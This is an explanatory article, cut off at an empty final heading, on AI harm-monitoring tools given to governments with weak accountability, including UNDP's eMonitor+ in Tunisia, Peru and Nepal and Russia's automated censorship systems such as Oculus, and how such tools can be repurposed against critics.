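# AI harm-monitoring tools supplied to governments with weak accountability

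## What harm-monitoring tools do and how their purpose can change

A harm-monitoring tool is software, or a set of sensors, that searches speech, images, internet traffic or physical places for a defined harm and reports what it finds. Governments use these tools against hate speech, disinformation, extremist propaganda, images of child abuse, poaching, illegal logging and illegal fishing. Some governments buy them, while others receive them from aid donors or have them built at home. The tools use artificial intelligence to sort the material because no staff could read every post on a social network or look at every photograph from a forest camera.

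A harm-monitoring tool can usually find other things too. Software that detects hate speech can also detect criticism of a minister, and cameras meant for wildlife can end up recording the people who live beside the forest, as happened at the Corbett Tiger Reserve in India. Repurposing a tool means using it against targets, or for ends, other than those it was supplied for. A tool that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is "dual-use" (export lawyers use the term for goods with both civilian and military uses). The damage from repurposing depends largely on whether anyone outside the government can find out about it and stop it.

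### From a post to a police file

Tools for very different harms work in much the same order, starting with collection. For online speech, a program copies posts from social networks, either through the network's own interface or by scraping, which means loading pages automatically and saving their contents. Privacy International (2026), a group that campaigns against abuses of data, told the UN human rights office that social media monitoring also takes in private messages, friendships, group memberships, photo tags, and the time and place of sharing. Other tools read traffic as it crosses a network, a method called deep packet inspection. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (Hamid, 2026) describes how governments in the Middle East and North Africa spent heavily on this method after the uprisings of 2011, with foreign vendors setting up the monitoring centres. Tools used in forests and at sea collect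 data with camera traps, drones and satellites.

A classifier, a model that assigns content to categories such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech", then typically gives each item a score. Most classifiers learn their categories from thousands of examples labelled by people, though some newer ones use a written rule instead. Someone sets a threshold, and every item that scores above it is flagged. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent posts. Human reviewers check some or all of the flags and pass on those they confirm to an authority, such as an election commission, a ministry, a park service or the police. The authority then acts, for example by asking a platform to delete a post, sending out a patrol or opening a criminal case.

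OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who had the chatbot polish sales pitches for a product named the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the software collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram, Reddit and other platforms, picked out calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and sent the results to Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not verify the pitches or establish whether anyone had used the software. The design is technically ordinary. An election commission monitoring incitement would need a very similar tool, with a different search target and a different recipient for the reports.

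### How many of the flags are wrong

Suppose that people in a country write 10 million posts a day and that 0.1% of them, or 10,000, break a rule against hate speech. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990,000 posts would produce 9,500 correct flags and 199,800 false ones. About 4.5% of its 209,300 flags, or one in 22, would be correct.

The trouble comes from the size of the innocent pile. If *p* is the share of posts that break the rule, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of innocent posts that it wrongly flags, then

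share of flags that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching every offending post (*r* = 1) would raise the share of correct flags only from 4.5% to 4.8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate *f* would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095%.

The example is more optimistic than reality in some respects and more pessimistic in others. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's own policy. At that rate, 12% of the example classifier's flags would be right. But the real classifiers they tested performed worse. None achieved both high precision (most flags are right) and high recall (most hateful posts are flagged) at any threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.1,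 a leading general model when they tested it, reached high recall only with very low precision.

A vendor's own test results may not show how well a tool works on real posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared hate speech classifiers on real posts and on short sentences that researchers write to test them. Average precision, a score that sums up performance over all thresholds, was 87.2% on the test sentences and 9.4% on the real posts. The best models also did better in five European languages, where they averaged 23.1%, than in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, where they averaged 9.3%.

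Operators can run a second, slower classifier on the posts the first one flags, as OpenAI describes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). If the second had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 9,025 correct flags and 3,996 wrong ones would remain, so 69% would be correct. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since two classifiers that both mistake swearing for hatred will go wrong on the same posts. Newer models will presumably do better than GPT-5.1, but there is a limit, because Tonneau and colleagues found that even their human annotators agreed only moderately on what counts as hate.

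A platform moderator reviews 600 to 800 items a day, so checking 209,300 flags once each in a day would take roughly 260 to 350 people. A ministry that hires thirty can read about a tenth of them. Reading the highest-scored flags first would still find many of the hateful posts, since about half of the hateful tweets in the 2026 audit fell within the top 3.2% of scores. What the ministry does with the unread flags matters more. A wrong flag on a platform can get someone's post removed, while in a police system it can leave a person's name on a watch list, often without their knowledge. Shahbaz and Funk (2019) warned of this in *Social Media Surveillance*, a study for Freedom House, a US organisation that rates countries on political and internet freedom.

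### Where the purpose can change

The same system can be switched from finding hate speech to finding posts that insult the president. The collection program copies the same posts, and the scores, the threshold, the reviewers' screens and the channel to the police stay the same. Someone has to supply a new set of labelled examples or, if the classifier takes its rule as text, a new sentence. If insults are as common as hate speech was, and the classifier errs at the same rates, each day it will flag 9,500 people who did insult the president and 199,800 posts by people who did not.

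Existing hate-speech classifiers most often go wrong by mistaking offensive posts for hateful ones. In the 2026 audit, offensive posts made up 38% of the top-scoring 0.5%. *HateDay* uses "offensive" for insults and swearing that do not attack anyone as a member of a group, so a rude remark about a president would normally count as offensive. Such posts were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. An officer who reviewed the false positives of a tool built only to detect hate speech would probably find many insults to politicians without changing any settings.

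The definition of hate also affects how much of it a study finds. Both studies sampled tweets from the same day, but *HateDay* found 0.7% of them hateful on average, against 0.29% in the later audit. The samples differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from how the studies treat political attacks. *HateDay* counts attacks on political groups as hate ("Greens are vermin" is one of its examples), and these made up 66% of the hate it found in German. The definition that Tonneau and colleagues later gave to GPT-5.1 excludes posts that are merely political. Researchers can defend either choice, but a government that writes its own definition is deciding whether its opponents' political attacks count as hate.

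Some governments have openly extended monitoring from harmful content to political speech. In 2018 reporters learned that Kazakhstan had paid $4.3 million for an automated monitoring tool, and screenshots showed a function to "detect materials that discredit the state". In February 2019 Pakistan announced a monitoring programme against extremism, hate speech and "antinational content". The last category can cover almost anything. A month later its interior ministry began investigating journalists and activists who had voiced support online for the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Shahbaz and Funk report both events but do not show that the new programme found the posts, though that is a natural inference. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a proposed "probe" that would scan six platforms for both extremist speech and ethnic, religious and political content.

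The people or places being watched can also change while the list of forbidden things stays the same. London's Metropolitan Police reportedly kept files on about 9,000 activists, many with no criminal record, using data scraped from social media. In Colombia, the authorities compiled secret dossiers on more than 130 politicians, journalists, trade unionists and activists, according to Dejusticia, a Colombian research group that works with Privacy International. An operator can enter such people's names without using a classifier, and the tool will then track them just as it would track a trafficker.

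A monitoring tool's purpose also depends on who receives its reports. A report of a threatening post can go to an election commission, which asks the platform to take it down, or to an interior ministry, which looks up the author. Transgender activists in Bogotá told researchers that they had organised a protest to demand police action on violence against trans women, and some said that the police they were criticising had monitored activists' posts and used the material in court.

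The data retention period is the least visible of these settings. If a tool keeps every post instead of deleting unflagged ones after a day, a later government can apply new rules to old posts. The Chinese vendor Semptian has advertised that its Aegis system can "store and analyze unlimited data", which a buyer might see as a convenience.

### What weak accountability looks like

A state has weak accountability when its courts, regulators, parliament and press cannot reliably discover, stop or remedy misuse by the authorities. Outsiders can check this without guessing at anyone's intentions. Has a judge ruled against the police or the intelligence service in a surveillance case, and did the agency comply? Does the country have a regulator that enforces data protection rules, and do its powers cover the police? Can a newspaper report on a monitoring contract without its reporters going to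 jail? Does the government publish what it bought, from whom and for how much? Can a person whom a tool has wrongly flagged find out, have the record erased and win compensation?

Most countries would get a mix of yes and no answers to these questions. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) summarises Freedom House's latest ratings, in which only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries rated "free" online. The United States is among these countries, but its standing has dropped, and Hendrix and Jahangir cite federal authorities' mass surveillance of online activists as one of the reasons. Argentina is also a mixed case. Amnesty International (2026) found that its government had widened the powers of the intelligence services through executive decrees and resolutions, and had bought at least $1.2 million of surveillance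 technology in 2024 and 2025, including social media monitoring tools. However, Amnesty was able to put a figure on the purchases, which an outside group could not do in many states.

The London files suggest that suppliers should not assume democracies are safe customers. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published in October 2026, lists a lack of transparency and redress among its main findings and describes the problem in both democratic and authoritarian states. A government can also become less accountable after a supplier has vetted it and delivered the tools. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) reports that global freedom fell in 2025 for the twentieth year running.

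### How the tools reach governments

The most familiar way for governments to get these tools is to buy them. Prices are low by the standards of state budgets: in 2019 Semptian quoted $1.5 million to $2.5 million to monitor five million people, or 30 to 50 cents each. Many of the sellers are European, and Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) faults the European Union for failing to stop exports to governments that violate rights. A sale at least involves a vendor, a contract and often a border crossing, and each gives someone a chance to refuse. How much the vendor can do afterwards depends on where the software runs. Vendors can usually see how customers use a hosted tool, which runs on the vendor's servers, but usually not an on-premises tool, which runs on the customer's.

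Aid is the second route. The United Nations offers election bodies eMonitor+, a tool for monitoring campaign speech. Aid can also include training. In September 2018 US Army personnel trained Philippine officials who were setting up a social media monitoring unit. The unit's official purpose was to counter disinformation from violent extremists, but the government freely labelled critical journalists as terrorists. The following spring Bangladesh cleared members of its Rapid Action Battalion, a force notorious for extrajudicial killings, to travel to the United States for training on software that monitors social networks by location. Donors have some leverage because they can stop paying, but they cannot take back what trainees have learned.

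Governments can also buy from domestic companies. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, paid the American company Palantir $42.3 million under a one-year contract for a database system that links people through records from border searches, data brokers and other sources. Export law does not apply to such domestic contracts, so any check has to come from the country's own institutions, which offer little protection where they are weak.

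Free open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, remove the customer relationship between supplier and user. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a content classifier, as an open-weight model in October 2025, for use in OpenAI's words "on infrastructure you control". ROOST, a group that develops open safety software and worked on the release, praised it in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* as a resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That helps a small forum that cannot afford a commercial classifier, but it also means that nobody can withdraw the model from a ministry. In the code that the "Peer Review" users were debugging, the model listed most often as the engine of their monitoring tool was a small version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model.

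### The case for supplying them

There is a serious argument for supplying harm-monitoring tools even to states with weak courts. Tonneau and colleagues cite research that associates online hate with attacks on refugees in Germany and with the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. An election commission that hears early of a rumour that one ethnic group is burning ballots may be able to answer it before a crowd gathers. Women who run for office face sexual threats and faked images, and some give up. A picture of child abuse may show a child who is still living with the abuser, and police won't look for the child if they never find the picture. Poachers work at night across reserves too large for a few dozen rangers to patrol.

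The states with the weakest institutions often have the fewest investigators, analysts and rangers for this work, and the platforms have not made up the difference. In the 2026 audit, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after posting, including some open calls for mass violence. Twitter removed scams and adult content far more often, which suggests that it could have removed hate if it had made that a priority. With the staffing the company reported, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were in effect unmoderated. The researchers also looked for an open hate-speech classifier made for Kenya and found none. Withholding tools from weak states therefore leaves the people most exposed to these harms with the least protection. It may not prevent repression either, because a government that wants to watch its critics can buy from Semptian or download a model for free.

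The case for these tools is strongest where the harm has a fixed definition that nearly every country shares, as with child abuse images. It is weaker for "disinformation" or "extremism", which officials can define more broadly. There is also less evidence that the tools help than that they are needed. Shahbaz and Funk wrote in 2019 that there was little if any public evidence that social media surveillance works better against serious crime than less invasive methods. Tonneau and colleagues showed that a platform could affordably take posts down with human reviewers in charge, which is quite different from police tracing who wrote them.

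### The usual safeguards

People who accept the case for supply but worry about repurposing usually propose one or more of three safeguards. End-use due diligence is a supplier's own checking, before and after delivery, of who will operate a tool (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use). Export controls let the supplier's government decide, by allowing it to require a licence before a listed item goes to a named user abroad. A catch-all control extends this to unlisted items whose expected use is dangerous. A human rights impact assessment is a structured study of whose rights a product or project may harm, how badly, and what would prevent it. It can cover a gift or a training course as well as a sale, but it can't stop any of them unless a law, a contract or the supplier's own rules make it binding.

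## eMonitor+: a UN tool for monitoring election speech

eMonitor+ is a set of programs that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency, offers to election commissions, media regulators and civil society groups. During a campaign it gathers public posts and news articles and searches them for hate speech, false claims and breaches of campaign rules. UNDP first built it in Tunisia in 2019, when many people saw the country as the one democracy to have come out of the Arab uprisings of 2011. Two years later the president seized power, and by the end of 2022 the electoral commission was filing complaints against news outlets. Anyone who knows only these facts will probably connect them, but the evidence for a connection is thin.

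### What the tool collects and who sees the results

*The use of Artificial Intelligence in electoral processes in Lebanon* (Selmi, 2022), by a UNDP specialist, describes a platform with two modules. One is a shared workspace where journalists check suspicious stories and publish what they find. The other monitors the press and social networks by scraping the Facebook and Twitter pages of candidates, influencers and news organisations, and trained monitors add further items by hand. Algorithms, some written by UNDP and some open-source, then sort the items by topic and tone and look for hate speech and violence against women. During Lebanon's 2022 parliamentary election, the platform analysed more than 250,000 posts in two months for the commission that supervises the country's elections, and monitors read 15,000 of them. Selmi said that UNDP combined the models with human readers because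 such models make mistakes and may carry bias from their training data. Most automatic flags are also wrong when hateful posts are rare.

UNDP's most detailed account of a deployment is *Use of Online Platforms in the Election of the House of Representatives* (2026), which covers Nepal's election of 5 March 2026. The team there had the software track 274 keywords in Nepali and English and 5,067 news websites. It processed 173,030 posts, and UNDP used about 144,000 of them to study hate speech. The software picked out 2,240 problematic words without any human check. UNDP did not trust it to decide whether a post was disinformation or broke the election code, so four monitors made those judgments on 417 posts they had found in their own social media feeds. Of these posts, 41% came from TikTok, and the automatic collection had missed them.

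The automated part of eMonitor+ was therefore fairly crude in Nepal. The form monitors filled in for each post could do more harm if misused. They saved a link and a screenshot, and recorded what kind of person or body had posted, which province the account came from, whom the post attacked and whether it called for a boycott of the election. The motives they could choose from included "Discrediting the Election Commission". They also graded the intensity of the speech on a scale from "disagreement" to "death threat".

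Researchers have good reasons to ask these questions. An election commission may want to know whether a boycott campaign is spreading, if only to explain to people why they should vote. But in most democracies a call for a boycott is lawful political speech, and screenshots sorted by whether they call for one would be very useful to a prosecutor in a country that punishes such calls. The monitors also counted 388 violations of the commission's code of conduct. Most involved false or manipulated content, but nine broke a rule against "undesirable allegations" that damage the reputation of the election, the commission or its staff. These counts don't measure how common such posts were, because the monitors searched for high-risk ones.

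The recipients of the results vary by country. In Mozambique, where the team collected more than 100,000 posts, the users of the findings were media organisations, electoral bodies, human rights commissions and civil society groups, according to UNDP's *eMonitor+* page. *Information Integrity for Electoral Institutions and Processes* (Hanafin, Idrizi and Fischer, 2024), UNDP's manual for its own staff, lists law enforcement agencies among the main beneficiaries of monitoring online abuse of women in politics. Involving the police is reasonable when a candidate is receiving death threats, but it also means that UNDP accepts them as beneficiaries of at least some kinds of monitoring.

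UNDP's statements about how far eMonitor+ has spread and how it is licensed conflict. The Nepal report gives more than 35 countries and calls the software proprietary, while UNDP's main *eMonitor+* web page gives four countries and calls it open-source. The web page may be older. The licence matters more than the number of countries, because a ministry could copy open-source software and run it without UNDP, whereas UNDP can close accounts on a platform it owns and hosts.

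### Tunisia before and after 2021

eMonitor+ came out of a larger project to support Tunisia's electoral authorities, which UNDP started in June 2015. It had a budget of about $8.2 million, with money from the European Union, Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and UNDP itself. The partners included the electoral commission, known by its French initials ISIE, and the broadcasting regulator, HAICA, as well as the Administrative Court and the audit court.

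In Tunisia's 2019 elections, undeclared political groups did much of the campaigning on Facebook, in breach of the country's rules, and neither the commission nor the regulator detected it, according to the local partner of Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group. That year UNDP and the regulator developed a platform to detect disinformation and breaches of campaign rules on social networks and news sites. *Evaluation of the project* (Weichselbaum, 2020), a review for UNDP, reports that the disinformation module was working in time for the elections and proved very useful. It does not report the same of the module for detecting campaign breaches, a task closer to policing.

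The commission was the project's most important partner, but the project achieved less with it than with any other partner. The commission's president, vice-president and several senior staff had resigned in 2017, and UNDP's advisers did part of its legal and training work themselves. The commission wanted further help, and at the start of 2020 Tunisia sent the UN a formal request. UNDP planned a second project for 2021 to 2025.

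On 25 July 2021 President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. He then ruled by decree, and in April 2022 he gave himself the power to choose the commission's members, whom parliament had previously elected. Chouikha (2025), in the *IEMed Mediterranean Yearbook*, blames these appointments for the commission's loss of credibility. Chouikha also says the regulator, UNDP's original partner on eMonitor+, is at a standstill under government control.

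In June 2022 the new commission set conditions for taking part in the campaign before a referendum on Saied's new constitution. ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, called on the commission to change the conditions and condemned its threats against people who urged a boycott. That September Saied issued Decree-Law 54, whose Article 24 sets a prison sentence of five years for deliberately spreading false news online to harm other people or public safety, and doubles the sentence when the target is a public official. The *Tunisia media landscape assessment* links the decree-law, with its "ambiguous and broad terms", to fear and self-censorship among journalists and activists in 2023.

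In December 2022 the commission lodged 24 complaints against media outlets and Facebook pages. The alleged offences dated from before the July referendum, according to Al-Monitor's *Tunisia electoral board threatens media rights* (2022), and 28 organisations accused the commission of "acting like a police force censoring public opinion and the media". In August 2024 a court sentenced Abir Moussi, leader of the opposition Free Destourian Party, to two years in prison for criticising the commission. Before the presidential election that October, the Administrative Court ordered the commission to put excluded candidates back on the ballot, but the commission refused. Saied won with 90.69% of the vote on a turnout of 28.8%.

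### Did the tool feed the complaints?

Showing that eMonitor+ helped the commission pursue its critics would require evidence that the commission had access to the platform, that the platform was still running in 2022, that it had detected the posts in the complaints, and that the commission relied on what it found.

The commission plausibly had access to the platform, but no source documents it. UNDP built the platform with the regulator, a separate body. The two institutions worked closely, and UNDP had helped them write joint rules on broadcasting during campaigns, so sharing a tool would have been natural. The project planned for 2021 to 2025 would have been an obvious way to give the commission its own access, but the plan doesn't show that the commission received it. By the time the new members took office, the regulator may no longer have been able to share anything.

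The software was in use in 2022, when UNDP's Tunisian team helped run it for the Lebanese election. Hanafin and colleagues also list Tunisia among the countries where UNDP projects monitored online abuse of women between 2020 and 2023. So some monitoring probably continued in Tunisia after the 2019 elections, but that doesn't establish that anyone there was still using the platform to look for breaches of campaign rules.

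The complaints targeted Facebook pages and the online press, which UNDP designed the platform to watch. This is weak evidence that the commission used it, because news outlets and political Facebook pages seek an audience, and an official with a phone could have found every item in the 24 complaints. Moussi's remarks were even easier to find, since she led a party and criticised the commission in public. The 28 organisations accused the commission of monitoring people's opinions, which suggests that somebody was watching but doesn't show how.

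No source shows that the commission used eMonitor+ flags, screenshots, trend reports or other output in any complaint. Nor does any source connect the tool to Moussi's conviction or any other prosecution under Decree-Law 54. The partner institution in Tunisia changed after UNDP had supported it, but misuse of the tool is undocumented. It remains possible, since a commission that had built cases from a UN platform would have little reason to say so publicly. The complaint files would help settle the question, as would a UNDP statement on who held accounts in 2022 and when it closed them.

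UNDP's legal drafting and training may have been more useful than the software it left behind. Its advisers drafted election regulations, worded so that most would also apply to later referendums. Weichselbaum counted this as an important and lasting achievement. He also praised the training of the regulator's media monitors, who could work without outside help by 2019. Development agencies are supposed to aim for such independence, but once a partner has it, the agency can no longer stop the partner's work by leaving. The UNDP drafts may have shaped the commission's referendum rules of June 2022, but no source traces the rules to them.

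UNDP seems to have changed its partners. In a report on its Tunisian governance work for 2023 to 2027, UNDP (2025) lists the interior and justice ministries, the Administrative Court and the audit court among its partners, but neither the commission nor the regulator. The list gives no date or reason for the end of electoral support, and it covers only one group of projects.

### Who runs it: Peru and Nepal

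In Peru, UNDP started with partners outside the state. The two core partners were Ama Llulla, a group of some 15 media outlets that check facts together, and Transparencia, a civil society organisation that observes elections. The network later grew to more than 20 organisations. Hanafin and colleagues report that, among more than 200,000 publications, the network found over 5,000 cases of hate speech and 700 of gender-based violence by prominent politicians, media outlets and opinion-makers. So the network mainly monitored people with some power. The partners published trend reports every two weeks and were open about how they collected the data, and academics and journalists used the material in their own work.

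A Peruvian government that wanted the network to start counting insults to the president would have to win over or intimidate a good part of the network, and the new category would then appear in published reports. The government could still harass the organisations or copy their published data, but it would not gain control of the tool by appointing new election commissioners, as Saied did in Tunisia. This favourable picture comes from UNDP's own case study, which is unlikely to dwell on what went wrong because it appears in a manual meant to spread good practice.

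Nepal's election commission, by contrast, planned to run eMonitor+ itself from its own dashboard, as Baral (2026) reported in January in *How is the Election Commission monitoring social media?* The election followed the protests of September 2025, which had brought in an interim government. Election Commissioner Sagun Shamsher Jabra said the system would report violations of the code immediately. Penalties for candidates went as far as cancelling their candidacies. Santosh Sigdel of the group Digital Rights Nepal warned that voters might censor themselves if they did not know what the software could see. The head of a national election observation committee objected to the army's role. The commission's spokesman answered that it was borrowing individual specialists from the army and police, not involving the institutions themselves, and that nobody would read private messages.

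A few days later a police spokesman, Abi Narayan Kafle, told a reporter, "We are using specialised software, eMonitor+". The same article, *As campaigns go digital, election integrity at stake* (Poudel, 2026), described a special cell for monitoring social media, with members from the army, two police forces and the intelligence department. By then the commission had asked agencies to act against 98 items of content.

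UNDP's accounts from after the election seem to conflict with Kafle's statement. *Monitoring Digital Media during Nepal's 2026 Elections* (UNDP, 2026) says that the commission did not use eMonitor+ to monitor social media and did the work with support from security agencies instead. The longer report adds that several commission officials, and others who monitored social media, attended training on the tool from 21 to 24 January. As the election approached, the commission's monitoring team decided that it could respond faster without eMonitor+. UNDP then had its own separate team run the tool and send the commission trend reports. Police officers may have tried the software around the time of the training, or Kafle may have described a plan as if it were already under way. Nothing published connects the 98 items to eMonitor+.

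The commission used some findings from the trend reports at its press meetings to discourage abuse and make the public aware of manipulated content. UNDP's *This time I voted for the new* quotes the commission's spokesman later thanking UNDP for this help with "strategic communication". UNDP says it intends the tool to be used this way. Riccardo Barranca, a senior adviser on UNDP's election project, said that the agency does "not advocate its use for sanctioning violators" of the code, but that the commission can speak out if abuse of women candidates rises.

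UNDP's other statements are in tension with this. The same article ends with Barranca's suggestion that the commission consider adopting eMonitor+ permanently as it prepares for the local elections likely in 2027. UNDP's final report recommends monitoring systems that "produce evidence" for holding users accountable and calls for "evidence-backed enforcement" of the code. A commission could reasonably read that as an invitation to use the tool for sanctions, and Nepal's commission had announced in January that it would.

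Nepal's commission monitored social media without eMonitor+, with soldiers and police in the room and less documentation than UNDP published. Voters might still be better off if the UN tool replaced that arrangement. But UNDP has not said that the security agencies would have to leave first, and if they stayed, they would gain the use of eMonitor+.

### What protocols and agreements can enforce

UNDP knew about the danger well before the Nepalese election. In their 2024 advice on monitoring social media, Hanafin and colleagues warned that governments "may misuse sensitive data for political or other purposes". To address this, they said UNDP's country offices "should seek to establish" clear protocols and agreements on how the parties collect, store and use data. Under this wording, a country office that fails to get an agreement could still go ahead.

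How much an agreement could achieve depends on who runs the software. While UNDP hosts the platform, it can enforce many terms by itself. It can decide who has an account, exclude the police, delete posts after the election and hand over totals instead of links and screenshots. Nepal ended up close to this, with UNDP's team running the tool and the commission receiving reports on trends. But that happened because the commission abandoned the tool, and a permanent handover would probably reverse it.

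Once a commission runs the platform itself or has exported the data, UNDP would depend on the commission to report its own breaches. UNDP could protest or suspend the project, but it has an interest in staying on good terms because it works in a country at the government's invitation. An agreement would also do little for a voter whose post ended up in a criminal complaint, since the voter would not be a party to it and the courts in a state with weak accountability might not help anyway. In Tunisia, the commission did not comply even with an order of the Administrative Court.

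UN rules require a formal request and an assessment before any electoral aid, but Tunisia made its request in early 2020, when nobody could have assessed the commission that Saied appointed in 2022. To address this, an agreement could end automatically if the law on the partner institution changes or the government replaces the institution's members outside the normal procedure. UNDP could then close the accounts without accusing anyone of misuse. In Tunisia, such a clause would have taken effect in the spring of 2022, months before the 24 complaints, but it could only have cut off access that UNDP still controlled.

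An agreement tied to an election has a natural end, after which UNDP can shut down the platform and delete its data. Some of the tool's supporters want to remove this limit. Selmi recommended monitoring social networks permanently, and UNDP's office in Peru planned to explore uses beyond electoral periods. Selmi also said that an institution with a permanent mandate needs a minimum of autonomy and a clear legal basis, both of which Tunisia's commission had when UNDP began to support it.

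## Russia: automated searches for banned content

The Russian government has kept adding to the list of content that officials may search for, and has paid Russian companies to automate the searching. The main agency is Roskomnadzor, the federal media and communications regulator, which keeps a national register of banned web pages. Its subsidiary, the General Radio Frequency Center (GRFC), does much of the searching. The police have their own software from a private firm.

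### How the list grew

The register started as a child protection measure. A July 2012 law let officials order blocks on pages with child abuse images, drug recipes or methods of suicide without going to court, starting that November. Courts could add pages with any other content banned under Russian law, which already included "extremist" material. *The Great Russian Firewall*, published by OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, dates the Kremlin's campaign against the free internet to the same year, when Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency amid mass protests. The timing is suspicious, although the harms named in the law were real.

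In December 2013 parliament let the Prosecutor General order the immediate blocking, again without a court order, of extremist content and calls to riot or join unsanctioned protests. The law took effect on 1 February 2014. On 13 March, three days before the referendum that Russia staged in occupied Crimea, Roskomnadzor blocked three opposition news sites (Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and Yezhednevny Zhurnal) and the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

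Prosecutors were also using the extremism laws against ordinary users. Human Rights Watch's *Online Jokes Are No Laughing Matter in Russia* (2018) reports that the authorities had registered 762 "extremist crimes" by August that year, many of them social media posts. Daniil Markin, a 19-year-old film student, faced up to five years in prison.

In March 2019 Putin signed laws against "fake news" and "blatant disrespect" for the state, with fines of up to 100,000 roubles for an individual's first offence. The next month, in the first disrespect case, a court in the Novgorod region fined Yuri Kartyzhev 30,000 roubles for insulting Putin on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. That summer a court in Yakutsk fined the journalist Mikhail Romanov over an article about an academic who said that security officers had tortured him. Days after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made spreading "false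 information" about the army a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison.

A study covered by The Moscow Times (2024) found that the number of articles of Russian law under which people can face prosecution for online posts rose from five to 25 in 14 years. The later additions include "LGBT propaganda", separatism and opposition to the war. Since September 2025 Russia has also fined people who deliberately search for extremist material, even if they never post any.

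### SEUSLAB and the blasphemous post

Since 2017, SEUSLAB, a company in Perm, has supplied police in dozens of regions with software that searches social networks. Its director, Evgeny Rabchevsky, told Bacchi (2021, *AI vigilantes fuel censorship fears in Russian cyberspace*) that the software could process a billion pages and chats a day. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested that figure. Rabchevsky said police used the software against terrorism, child pornography, drug crime and "destructive subcultures", which he said included propaganda for child suicide and calls for violence. He also said the authorities used it to "assess social tensions", and that the firm had recently built a tool to monitor social media during protests.

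The Thomson Reuters Foundation, for which Bacchi was reporting, saw court documents from a 2019 case showing that the authorities used SEUSLAB's tool to bring extremism charges against a woman who had written in a post that there was no "pederast god". This is much stronger evidence than anyone has produced about eMonitor+ in Tunisia, because it links a named tool to a particular prosecution. But Bacchi does not report the verdict, or whether the software found the post by itself or an officer who already knew of the woman used it to search her page. If the software found the post by itself, it was searching the population at large for blasphemy, whereas an officer searching her page could have done the same work by hand.

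The evidence linking most other cases to software is weaker. Damir Gainutdinov, a lawyer with the human rights group Agora, believed that an automated system lay behind more than 1,000 fines that journalists and bloggers received in 2020 for online speech, because the notices all had the same wording. Officials copying from a template would also produce notices with the same wording.

Police can also find posts by ordinary browsing, and many cases start with someone else's report. *(Con)trolling the Web* (Gabdulhakov, 2020), a study of the arrests of social media users, describes vigilantes who work with the state's support. In the first case under the 2025 law on searches, the suspect's internet provider told the Federal Security Service (FSB) what he had viewed, according to *Expansion of anti-extremism and anti-terrorism legislation*, from the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA). The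 EUAA's *Use of legal instruments against journalists* cites a count of 81 fines in 2024 for involvement with "undesirable" organisations, mostly banned news outlets. The Yakutian branch of Centre E, the anti-extremism police, initiated 34 of them and reportedly monitored social media for links to those outlets. One regional office can apparently account for more than 40% of the national total, with or without special software.

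Regional governments still hire monitoring contractors. In March 2026 the deputy governor of the Sverdlovsk region said that a contractor was scanning 4.6 million teenagers' accounts around the clock for banned content, "destructive" behaviour and suicidal thoughts (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026). Reports go to the education ministry and to schools, which work with the family. She said the main goal was prevention, and she did not name the company. The whole region has only a little over four million inhabitants, so the contractor may be counting accounts outside the region or several per child, or the number may be wrong. The system will do some good if it identifies suicidal children early, but the same scan also collects teenagers' political opinions.

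### What the designers of Oculus wanted it to find

Oculus is Roskomnadzor's system for finding banned content in pictures and video. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from the Cyberpartisans, a Belarusian hacker group that broke into the GRFC's network and gave journalists more than two terabytes of documents and messages. The group announced the break-in in November 2022.

According to *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023), an investigation by the Russian news outlet IStories, which had access to the leak, researchers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology did the preparatory study. In August 2022 the GRFC hired the Russian company Eksikyushn RDC to build the system in four months for 58 million roubles, a little under $1 million at the time. Outside experts said that nobody could build such a system so quickly for that money. The plan for 2022 to 2024 came to 445 million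 roubles.

Meduza's *Roskomnadzor sets aside 58 million rubles for system to find banned content* (2022) reports that the public tender listed disrespect for the authorities and calls for illegal gatherings alongside terrorism, suicide methods and drug manufacture. A more detailed internal annex covered caricatures of the president, sexual innuendo about him, comparisons of him to Hitler, a werewolf or a traitor, positive attitudes to demonstrations, and men wearing make-up. On 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, the GRFC added the paragraphs on insulting the president and on calls to overthrow the government.

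Meduza's *A 'Wild Boar' trained by Yandex* (2023) lists labels that staff put on the training pictures, including "Putin depicted as a crab" and "the president in a dumpster". The model could learn to recognise "calls for disorderly conduct" from photographs of Navalny and his team, the white-blue-white flag of the anti-war opposition, and the Kremlin on fire. A classifier trained on such examples would presumably flag a news photograph of Navalny as readily as a call to join a march that shows his face.

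In public, the GRFC spoke of the need to analyse and counter "information attacks in graphic content", according to TechRadar's *Russia launches AI monitoring tool Oculus to beef up its censorship machine*. But IStories found that the main goal in the internal presentations was to recognise protest activity.

### What Oculus has been shown to do

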